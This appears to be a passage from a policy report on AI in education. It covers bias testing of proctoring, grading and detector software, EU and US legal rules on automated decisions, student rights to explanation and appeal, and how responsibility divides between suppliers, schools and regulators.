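She took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints. In an interim ruling in December 2022, the institute held that she had given enough evidence to suspect discrimination. She had shown that the software had trouble with her face, and research suggested that face recognition generally works less well on darker skin. The university then had to prove that it had not discriminated.

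The university's first defence was too weak to refute the suspicion. According to DUB's *Proctorio was widely used during Covid*, Proctorio's investigation was not public, and the university had not supplied any information on how long other students took to log in. The institute gave the university ten weeks to refute the suspicion.

The university succeeded. In its final ruling, on 17 October 2023, the institute accepted that her problems had other causes, including a poor connection and her glasses, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all*. It did not blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university had acted under the pressure of the pandemic and relied on what Proctorio told it. But the university had taken seven months to deal with her complaint, and Ad Valvas' *VU didn’t discriminate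 with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the institute found discrimination in how the university handled it.

VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) says that no discrimination occurred "in this individual case", so the ruling does not clear the software in general. A student's glasses can explain one failed login, but the program may still recognise some groups less well than others. A university that buys such software today has time to test it and should not expect the same leniency.

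Shifting the burden of proof matters because the university and the supplier hold the logs. The shift gives them a reason to collect the right data before anyone complains. Suppose the program fails to find the faces of 5% of lighter-skinned students and 10% of darker-skinned ones. A trial would need about 430 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot for one university, but not for a supplier with many clients. This incentive is weaker than a court's would be, because the institute's decisions are not binding and it cannot impose fines or award damages.

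### Bias in language-model grading

Essay marks have no false-positive rate, so an exam body can instead subtract the mark given by independent human markers from the machine's mark and compare the average difference between groups. Johnson and Zhang (2024) did this in *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays*, using more than 13,000 essays by US students that people had marked from 1 to 6. The language model GPT-4o marked about 0.9 points too low for White, Black and Hispanic students, and about 1.1 points too low for Asian American students. An exam body that noticed only that the marks were too low overall might add 0.9 to every mark, which would leave Asian American students' marks about 0.2 points too low.

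More recently, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?* Using a collection of over 25,000 essays, they asked GPT-4o to guess whether each writer was a native English speaker and, separately, to mark the essay. The marking errors for non-native speakers were larger when the model correctly identified them as non-native. This does not prove that the guess affected the mark, because essays with obvious signs of a second language may be harder to mark.

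*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) avoids that problem by keeping the essay the same and changing only the description of the student. Four language models wrote comments on 600 essays by eighth graders. When the description mentioned race, language background or a disability, the comments often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. A student might enjoy such comments but learn less from them, and a test that checks only for harsh treatment would miss this.

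A school can prevent some of this bias by withholding the student's identity from the model. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this will not be enough, because the writing itself contains clues. All three studies used models that developers have since replaced, so they show what to test for but not whether a current product is biased.

An exam body can test a grading product for bias on the same double-marked essays it uses to measure accuracy, as long as the markers did not know who wrote them. If the gap between machine and human marks typically varies by 0.8 points from essay to essay, about 250 essays per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.2 points. Human markers may have the same biases as the machine, so the exam body should also submit copies of the same essay with different names or descriptions attached. Any consistent difference between the copies' marks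 must come from the machine.

### Using sensitive data for the test

A school must know students' ethnicity to compare a system's error rates by ethnicity, but European data-protection law generally forbids processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex, family income and home language are not special categories, so schools can test for gaps by these characteristics under the ordinary rules.

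The EU AI Act has always made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The amendments of July 2026 moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to schools that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of all other AI systems. According to the preamble of the amending law, bias can also come from how an institution uses a system, and from systems that are not high-risk. A school can now rely on the exception to test an early-warning system, whether or not that system is on the high-risk list.

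The conditions in *Article 4a*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are strict. The tester must show that no other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would be good enough. It must use pseudonyms or similar protections, restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, delete the data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, and record why the data was needed. EU data-protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for such limits to remain, according to the National Law Review.

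Because of the ban on sharing, a school cannot send the supplier a list of students' ethnic origins. It can obtain the supplier's score for each student, match the scores to ethnicity on its own computers, and return only the error counts for each group. The duty to delete makes the test harder to repeat, since the school may have to collect the information again. Many European schools have never recorded ethnicity, so the permission is of little use to them. They would have to ask students to volunteer the information, and those who agree may not be typical.

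Article 4a states that the wider permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says more broadly that the amendment creates no obligation to perform bias detection, which could wrongly suggest that nobody has one. The European Union says in the same preamble that developers of high-risk systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias. That duty comes from Article 10 and applies from 2 December 2027. Article 4a places no equivalent duty on a school that only uses a system, or on the developer of a dropout model that falls outside the high-risk list, so a ministry that wants those systems tested will have to require it.

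### US law after July 2026

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all public schools and most universities. For decades, Education Department regulations also covered "disparate impact", where a neutral rule unintentionally harms one group more than another. This part of federal law best fitted biased software, because a model can produce unequal errors that nobody intended.

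The department's civil-rights office could investigate such a rule, and the school then had to show that the rule was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed. Private individuals have been unable to sue on this ground under Title VI since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, so students depended on the department to act. Its enforcement varied by administration. According to Education Week (2026), the Obama administration issued guidance in 2014 that applied the idea broadly to school discipline, the first Trump administration withdrew that guidance, and the Biden administration did not restore it.

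The U.S. Department of Education has now given up this power. Its *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, effective 24 July 2026. The department argues that the change follows the original meaning of the statute, avoids constitutional problems and lowers costs for schools. The Justice Department had made the same change in December 2025 (U.S. Department of Education, 2026). In September, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (2026) described a wider shift in how the administration enforces civil rights in schools.

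The department issued the rule without first asking for public comment, relying on an exemption for matters relating to grants and contracts. In *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), the law firm Nixon Peabody expected challengers to dispute that exemption in court and advised institutions not to treat the position as settled.

Before the rule change, a family who speaks Spanish at home could have complained that the graduation scorecard wrongly flags students like their child twice as often, and the department could have made the district justify it. That complaint now needs evidence of intentional discrimination. The rule does not change state law, and Nixon Peabody lists California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states where schools may still be held responsible for unequal effects. Complaints about sex or disability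 fall under other statutes.

A model that takes race as an input explicitly treats students differently by race, so a challenger does not need to rely on disparate impact. The same applies to a lower threshold for one racial group, even if the district introduced it to correct an unfair gap. Under current federal enforcement, a district therefore takes less legal risk by leaving a gap alone than by closing it with an explicit racial adjustment. A district can close the gap without such an adjustment by improving the inputs, lowering the threshold for everyone or targeting whole schools.

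Districts still have reasons to run the test. Federal regulations require them to keep compliance data and provide it on request, and Nixon Peabody points out that data showing an institution applied neutral criteria consistently can be its best defence against a claim of intentional discrimination.

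## Giving students reasons, human review and an appeal

A system can pass every group test and still be wrong about a particular student. That student needs to learn of the result, see the reasons, correct any false data, have a person reconsider the case, and appeal to an outside body if the school refuses to change its decision. Including these five steps in a school's policy does not ensure that they help the student in practice.

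| Step | What makes it real | What makes it a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | It arrives with the result and names the system | A page on the school's website mentions AI |
| Reasons | The student can check them against the record | They list inputs or cite "our criteria" |
| Correction | The school recalculates the result and tells everyone who saw the old one | The school amends the record but leaves the result alone |
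| Human review | The reviewer reads the student's work or record and can change the outcome | The reviewer confirms that the software produced the score |
| Outside appeal | An independent body can see the evidence and order a new decision | The body checks only that the school followed its own procedure |

Schools can easily correct a student's record without correcting the score based on it. Suppose a student has four points on the graduation scorecard, two for missing 14% of school days and two for failing a core course. A clerk had recorded field trips as absences, and the student actually missed only 8%. The student should have two points and no flag, but amending the attendance record will not remove the flag unless the district also recalculates the score.

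These steps also have to finish before the harm becomes permanent. An applicant gains little from winning an appeal in October if the course filled in September, so a university that uses a model in admissions should hold back some places for successful appeals.

### Houston: a score that nobody could correct

The Houston teachers' case shows how secrecy in the second step can keep all the later ones from working. The district bought its scores from the software company SAS, and even the district could not recalculate them. SAS's system, EVAAS, compared the growth in students' test results with average growth and attributed the difference to the teacher.

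A teacher who found a mistake still could not get it fixed. The district had told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge, Stephen Smith, reasoned that because the scores depended on one another, no teacher could verify a score without the data behind every score.

Smith rejected the teachers' argument that the system was too inaccurate to be lawful and let only the claim about fair procedure go forward. A public employer may therefore be allowed to use a crude measure only if people have some means of checking it. This was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and because the case settled, no higher court reviewed it.

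The ruling also depended on the teachers having a legal interest in their jobs. Public school students in the United States have a comparable interest in their education. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that even for a short suspension, a school must tell the student the charge, explain the evidence if the student denies it, and give the student a chance to respond. A school that suspended a student because of an unexplained cheating score would have trouble explaining the evidence. Applicants a university has never admitted usually have no such protection.

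### When European law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

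The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, made it harder for an institution to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the software produced. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that lenders made the actual decisions.

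The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

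Many universities are in the lender's position. If a university has 5,000 applicants, its staff can read only 2,000 applications, and a model chooses which ones they read, the other 3,000 applicants are always rejected because of their low ranking. The ranking is then very probably an automated decision about those 3,000, even though admissions officers choose carefully among the rest. A dropout flag is probably outside Article 22 if it leads a counsellor to read the student's file and the counsellor sometimes does nothing.

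The Court did not say how often staff must depart from a score before they stop drawing strongly on it. A university can at least record how often its officers overrule the model in the cases they read. A rate of 40% would make their involvement hard to dismiss, but at 1% a regulator will ask what their review adds.

A public school that makes automated decisions will struggle to find an exception. It seldom has a contract with its students, and consent means little if a student cannot refuse. The remaining option is national legislation, which the Court said must at least preserve the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision. The GDPR's non-binding preamble also states that such decisions should not concern a child.

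### What counts as an adequate explanation

For automated decisions, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *CK contre Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In its summary of the ruling, the court says that the credit-rating company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied".

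The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. A complex formula is not enough, because few people could learn anything from it. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. A national law cannot replace that weighing with a rule that always protects trade secrets.

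This standard is hard to meet with an opaque admissions model. "We considered your marks and your personal statement" would not meet it. "With 15 instead of 13 in mathematics, you would have been on the shortlist" comes much closer, provided the statement is true of the model and the applicant understands that the same marks might not be enough next year. Because the standard includes the word "actually", a plausible reason that played no part in the result would not meet it either, since it does not describe what the university applied.

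Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR leaves out. If a school relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects a student, and the student considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the school must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty applies even if a teacher genuinely made the decision. The wording is weaker than the Court's test because a school could describe what the system did in the process without explaining why it gave the student a particular score.

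The start date of this right is unclear for the same reason as the start of registration, but December 2027 is the more likely date.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the school must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These are duties about design and staffing. They do not entitle a student to have anyone look at a particular grade again, so the two laws together leave some gaps:

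| Situation | Right to an explanation | Right to human review |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system, and nobody reads the student's case | GDPR and AI Act | GDPR |
| High-risk system, and a teacher genuinely decides | AI Act | Neither law |
| Detector run on homework, and a teacher genuinely decides | Neither law | Neither law |

Students in the last two rows can still use the GDPR to see and correct their personal data, and national education law may give them an appeal. A ministry writing its own rule should start with the last row, where students have neither right.

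### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required institutions to look for discrimination before a system harmed anyone. Developers and deployers would have had to use reasonable care, and Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* also lists risk-management programmes and impact assessments as requirements. The law would also have given people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human.

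The law never took effect. A presidential order in December 2025 criticized it as excessive regulation, an AI developer sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case against the state (Holland & Knight, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, and focuses on what people learn after a decision goes against them. Under this law, a university no longer has to look for bias in its admissions model, but it must tell rejected applicants that it used the model. State discrimination law still applies.

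The duties apply only if a system "materially influences" a decision about educational enrolment or opportunity, among other things. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. The duties therefore cover a model that ranks applicants, but not software that only files their documents. This test is broader than Article 22 because the law applies even when a person makes the final decision.

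The attorney general's office, which has to write the detailed rules, proposed two versions of the test in August. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* (2026), both versions treat an output that narrows the options or sets a threshold as influential unless someone shows otherwise. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks the state to narrow this presumption. It also argues that parts of the revised draft of 6 October go further than the statute.

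The law excludes "classroom personalization" and routine student support that does not materially influence a covered decision. A dropout flag that leads only to tutoring is therefore probably exempt, but one used to keep a student out of an advanced course probably is not. It is less clear whether an ordinary grade counts as a decision about an educational opportunity.

An institution covered by the law has four main duties to students:

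| Duty | What the statute requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A clear statement before the institution uses the system | A prominent public posting is enough |
| Explanation | Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a plain account of the decision and the system's role | No mention of reasons |
| Correction | On request, instructions for correcting false personal data | Predictions, scores and opinions are exempt |
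| Human review | On request, reconsideration by a trained person with authority to change the decision | Only "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The definition of human review is one of the best in any current law. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, which includes reading the essay if its grade is disputed. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output, and must not default to that output. The phrase "commercially reasonable" undermines the definition, because reviews are most expensive for the institutions that automate the most decisions.

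The exemption for scores does less harm than it appears to if the school recalculates them from corrected data. A student cannot demand that the school change a risk score from 62% to 40%, but can correct the attendance figure used to calculate it and then ask for a review of the decision. The statute does not expressly require the school to rerun the model with the corrected figure, so the final rules should.

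The missing reasons are a bigger problem, and the draft rules go well beyond the statute in addressing it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft, would require institutions to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome specifically and accurately. If a risk score was one of those reasons, they would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. An institution that could not explain how the system influenced the decision would break the law. That would come close to banning opaque models when nobody can verify the reasons for their outputs, at least for decisions that harm students.

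The draft's examples set a lower standard than the European test. In one, a private high school rejects an applicant because of the applicant's middle-school record and "inferences about your future academic performance" drawn from social media. The draft presents this wording as adequate, but the applicant would not learn which posts counted, what the school inferred from them or whether a better record would have changed the decision.

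Enforcement is the law's weakest part. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and students cannot sue under them. If a violation looks fixable, the institution gets 60 days to correct it before any action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This grace period expires in 2030. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw quotes the attorney general's office as planning to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", so a student with an ordinary complaint is unlikely to get much help.

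### Does the Colorado law cover public schools and universities?

The law almost certainly covers private universities. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that it applies to nonprofits and to organizations of any size, unlike California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect the same day but bind only larger businesses and those that mainly trade in personal data.

It is uncertain whether the law covers public institutions. It defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", which is an odd description of a school district, and never states that public bodies are included. However, it has special provisions for institutions subject to FERPA, the federal student-records law. These provisions refer to a "district complaint or appeal process", a phrase that would have little purpose if school districts were exempt. The list of covered fields also includes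 essential government services. The better reading is that public schools and universities are covered, but a court could disagree, and the attorney general should settle the question in the final rules.

Even if they are covered, the special provisions may weaken the right to review. An institution subject to FERPA can use its existing procedures if they offer a reasonable way to request correction and, "where applicable", reconsideration. Under another clause, it needs no separate review process if it already has "a correction or human review" process to comply with FERPA. A district could argue that its procedure for correcting records is enough. But FERPA's procedure deals with inaccurate records and does not let a student contest the judgement behind a grade or placement. A district that wants to honour the purpose of the law should add a review of the decision itself.

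### Accusations based on AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector's result is particularly hard to appeal because it gives the student almost no evidence to dispute. Unlike a plagiarism checker, which shows the matching source for a teacher to read, a detector returns a probability, and the student has to prove that they did not use AI to write the text.

Many early detectors measured how predictable each word was to a language model, on the theory that machines choose more predictable words than people do. Writers with a smaller vocabulary also choose more predictable words. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The detectors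 were nearly always right about essays by American eighth graders. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share labelled as AI-written fell to about 12%.

The sample was small, and suppliers have since changed their products. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and AI-written counterparts, and found much lower error rates. The best commercial product, Pangram, wrongly flagged almost no medium or long human-written passages, while the open-source detector was far too inaccurate for serious decisions. The claim that no detector works is therefore out of date. However, the passages came from texts such as news articles, reviews and novels, so the study does not establish the error rate for coursework by second-language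 students.

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false accusations when a university checks every essay. A detector with a 1% rate would wrongly flag 500 of 50,000 honest essays, and one with a 0.1% rate would flag 50. Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation in 2023, when it switched off Turnitin's detector. It had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so the rate of about 1% that Turnitin claimed would have meant about 750 false accusations.

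The probability that a flagged student cheated depends on how many other students cheated. Suppose the detector catches 80% of AI-written essays. If students hand in 5,000 AI-written essays, it flags 4,000 of them along with the 500 honest ones, and 11% of the accused are innocent. If they hand in only 500, it flags 400, and 56% of the accused are innocent. A panel told that "the detector is 99% accurate" will probably not realise that this describes both situations.

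The rate of false accusations can also be much higher for one group than the overall 1%. If second-language students wrote 5,000 of the honest essays and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, those students receive 250 of the 500 false accusations. The rate for everyone else is then just under 0.6%.

The risk to each student also builds up over time. If the errors are independent, someone who hands in ten honest essays a year for three years has a 26% chance of at least one false accusation. The errors probably are not independent, since a style that triggers the detector once may trigger it again. Fewer students would then be accused, but some of them repeatedly, and a panel could easily mistake the repetition for proof.

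Disputes over alleged AI use show how badly the procedure can go. In 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' work into ChatGPT, asked whether ChatGPT had written it, and withheld grades when the answer was yes. ChatGPT cannot reliably recognise its own writing, and students had to defend themselves with timestamped drafts. Australia's public broadcaster reported in 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. Some students waited months with their results withheld. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

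A university that keeps a detector should treat a flag only as a reason to look further. The teacher can ask the student to talk through the argument, compare the essay with earlier supervised work and check for invented references. Drafts can help to clear a student, but the lack of them should not count as evidence of guilt, because many of these students were never told to keep them. If the only evidence at the end is the detector's score, the university should drop the case. Some students who cheated will escape punishment under this rule. If that is unacceptable for a course, a supervised or oral assessment is a better remedy than a panel that puts more trust in the score.

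### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Nearly all these safeguards depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong. The evidence on whether people do is mixed, and most of it comes from outside education.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced group rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group was misled less often, but its accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

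*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child-protection staff in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow a risk model's recommendation when its score was wrong. A technical fault had caused the model to show some wrong scores, and nobody had told the staff about it. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form a view without the score.

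A third possibility is that people defer selectively. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked Dutch participants to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. But in one experiment, they followed negative predictions more readily when the teacher came from an ethnic minority. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants, so it may not be general.

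The contrast between the first two studies suggests that independent evidence matters, though the jobs differed in many other ways. A school can act on this with little extra effort by having the reviewer reach a provisional view before seeing the machine's result. It also has to allow enough time. If a fair review of a cheating accusation takes two hours, 500 accusations take 1,000 hours. A university that allows only 50 hours gives reviewers six minutes per case, so they will mostly agree with the detector.

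A school can check whether reviewers are doing their job by planting known wrong results among the ordinary cases. This is better than measuring the share of results they overturn, because a low share could mean an accurate system or a careless reviewer. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, they catch about 75% of errors, with a rough 95% range from 62% to 88%. The school must remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

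### Ofqual's limit on AI marking, and appeals to outside bodies

Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, requires human judgement in marking. In its 2024 policy on regulating AI, it said that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would break its rules, and gave bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency as its concerns. Exam boards may still use AI in other ways, such as checking the quality of human marking.

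This is a sensible limit given how little students can learn from an opaque marker, but the word "sole" leaves the same loophole as "solely" in the GDPR. An examiner could count as a second marker after only glancing at the software's proposed mark and accepting it. Ofqual could instead require the examiner to mark first, with the software then flagging large disagreements for another person to resolve. The examiner would then exercise real judgement, and the software would still be useful.

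Appeals against human marking are also limited. When a school in England challenges an exam mark, the exam board's reviewer changes it only if there was a marking error, and must keep any mark that a reasonable examiner could have given. This standard works tolerably for human examiners, who can defend their marks by pointing to the mark scheme. It is hard to apply to a model that might give the same essay 11 on one run and 13 on another. A student whose mark came partly from software should be entitled to a fresh human mark without first having to prove an error.

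Ofqual's review service, the last stage for exam results, checks whether the exam board followed the proper procedures but does not re-mark the work. University students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which also cannot overrule academic judgement but can find that a misconduct process was unfair. Both bodies could do more about automated results if the rules made it a procedural fault to withhold the system's name, output and known error rate from the student.

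### Reasons from a scorecard and from an opaque grader

A school can write the reasons for a scorecard's result directly from the calculation:

"You have 4 points, 2 because our records show you missed 14% of school days and 2 because you failed algebra. We flag students with 3 or more points. If you missed 10% of days or fewer, you have 2 points and we will remove the flag."

The student can check both facts, repeat the sum and see which correction would matter. The letter easily meets the European Court's test, and it would meet Colorado's draft rules. The student can also use it to object to the rule itself, perhaps because the absences were for hospital treatment. The scorecard cannot be used to judge that objection, so the letter should identify who will decide it.

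An opaque grader might produce something that reads just as well:

"Your essay received 11 marks out of 20. The structure is clear, but your conclusion goes further than your evidence supports."

The student can check whether the conclusion is overstated, but not how many marks, if any, they lost for it, because the comment may not describe what determined the mark. Rewriting the letter in plainer language would not help, and giving separate marks for each criterion would narrow the dispute but not settle it.

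For a grade that counts, the exam body should instead have an examiner mark the essay without seeing the software's result and write the reasons:

"Your mark is 14. An examiner gave your essay this mark because you support two of your three claims with evidence from the text. A language model had proposed 11, but the examiner had not seen that mark."

If 5% of 50,000 candidates ask for a new mark and each re-mark takes 20 minutes, examiners will need about 830 hours. The exam body should add the cost of those hours to the price of the software before deciding whether automated marking is cheaper.

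## Assigning responsibility before purchase and during use

An appeal can correct one student's result, but the same fault will affect other students until someone fixes the system. Fixing it involves at least four organisations: the company that supplies the underlying model, the company that builds the educational product, the school, and the authority that supervises them. Each sees only part of what happens, so all four can easily assume someone else has checked.

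| Party | Before purchase | During use | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Documents the model and its limits | Announces new versions | What schools use the model for |
| Software company | Tests the product and writes the instructions | Monitors errors across its clients | Students' later results |
| School | Studies the likely effect on its own students | Checks results, keeps logs, suspends the system | The inside of the model |
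| Authority | Sets the rules | Investigates and penalises | Daily use in each school |

The EU AI Act roughly divides the work between model suppliers and software companies. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, suppliers of the most powerful general models must test them for large-scale dangers and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a supervisor within the European Commission. A school can't learn from these tests and reports whether the model marks essays fairly, so the software company has to find out.

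Two grading tools in the same school could also have different regulators. According to Orrick, the AI Office alone supervises a product when the same company makes both the product and the general model it runs on, while national authorities supervise most others.

### When a school uses a general chatbot for grading

If a school buys a general chatbot for lesson planning and then uses it to mark final exams, it has changed the chatbot's purpose. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the school legally becomes the developer of a high-risk system. It then needs a technical file, a quality-management system and a conformity assessment for software whose inner workings it cannot inspect.

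The chatbot company would normally have to hand over documents, explain known failures and give access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, and any careful supplier of a general chatbot will state this. The school then has to meet all the duties with almost none of the information it needs to do so.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a company should not have to answer for a use it clearly ruled out. For most schools it amounts to a ban on marking final exams this way, which is probably the right result, but many schools will not know about the rule.

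Responsibility is even less clear when one teacher marks with a chatbot without telling anyone. The Act's duties fall on whoever uses a system under their own authority, and the school could say it never authorised this. A short written policy would help more than waiting for a court to decide. It should name the chatbots staff may use, ban their use for summative marking, and specify who must correct the marks if someone breaks the rule.

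A university can also become the developer by putting its own name on a high-risk product or by substantially modifying one, for instance by retraining a purchased admissions model on data from its applicants. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on these situations, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### Risk management and impact assessment

Under Article 9, the developer of a high-risk system must list the foreseeable risks, including those from predictable misuse, reduce them, and test the system against limits set beforehand. The developer must also revise the list throughout the system's life and consider whether the system could harm people under 18.

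The list is useful only if a test could show its entries to be wrong, which no test could do for "Risk of inaccurate marks: low". A better entry for an essay grader would be "Padding may raise marks. We will submit 200 essays with an added paragraph that adds no content, and resubmit the originals unchanged. The share of essays that gain marks with padding may exceed the share that gain marks unchanged by no more than 5 percentage points."

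The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out their own assessment before first using the system. The private organisations probably include many private schools and universities. The school must describe how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they may suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the school will do if harm occurs. It must send the results to the supervising authority. It may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including the developer's, but must update anything that no longer fits.

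A school could use the district's own figures to fill in the graduation scorecard's entry on harm: "Among students who will not graduate on time, we expect to miss 60% of those who speak another language at home and 53% of those who speak English. Teachers will nominate students we miss. The head of student services will review the gap in July." This would be much more useful to the authority than "possible bias, mitigated by human oversight", which omits the size of the gap and who will review it.

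The 2026 amendments let schools refer to any data-protection assessment they have already written, and the European Union has told the AI Office to produce a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. This will save time, but schools may give little thought to a questionnaire they can complete in an afternoon. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that national governments may exceed, whereas they cannot add to developers' duties in the same way. On that reading, a ministry could require assessments for dropout models that fall outside the high-risk list.

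In the United States, Colorado has dropped its requirement for impact assessments, but some model laws would introduce them. ExcelinEd's *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026) defines an impact assessment as a documented evaluation of a system's purpose, data, accuracy, fairness, bias testing and human oversight. The definition is good, but the model law's stated purpose covers only tools that interact directly with students in teaching, so the law seems not to cover a scorecard that sends flags to counsellors.

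### Who checks the developer's claims

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. For every listed area except biometrics, the European Commission's *Article 43* leaves this assessment to the developer, which checks its own quality system and technical file, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. A school that sees the mark on a grading product is therefore relying on the company's assessment of its own work.

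A product that also falls under the biometrics entry, as some exam monitoring might, may need to be assessed by an outside body if its developer has not fully applied the official standards. Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

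Outside assessment would cost more, take longer and depend on scarce experts. The Act lets the European Commission require it later for education, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough qualified bodies exist. Until then, a school that wants an independent check has to ask for one in the contract.

An audit requirement also has to specify what the auditor will check. Common certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 concern information security, and ISO 42001 concerns how a company manages AI. A company can hold all three and still sell a grading tool that marks second-language students too low. In a useful audit, the auditor runs the product on cases the developer has not seen and reports the errors. Someone other than the developer should choose the auditor and set the pass mark.

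### What three sets of purchasing rules bind a company to

US state and local AI contracts "overwhelmingly lack provisions for transparency, fairness, and accountability", according to *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026) from NASPO, an association of state purchasing officials. Three recent documents offer different ways to improve this.

*Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety*, a June 2026 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that states set purchasing rules for school AI, require impact assessments for high-risk systems, encourage monitoring and incident response, and run programmes to help districts and hold suppliers to account. It also proposes training superintendents and prohibiting or strictly limiting predictive policing in schools. States could do this with their existing powers. The memo's warning about liability for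 disparate impact under Title VI is out of date, because the federal government removed that liability from the education regulations six weeks after the memo appeared.

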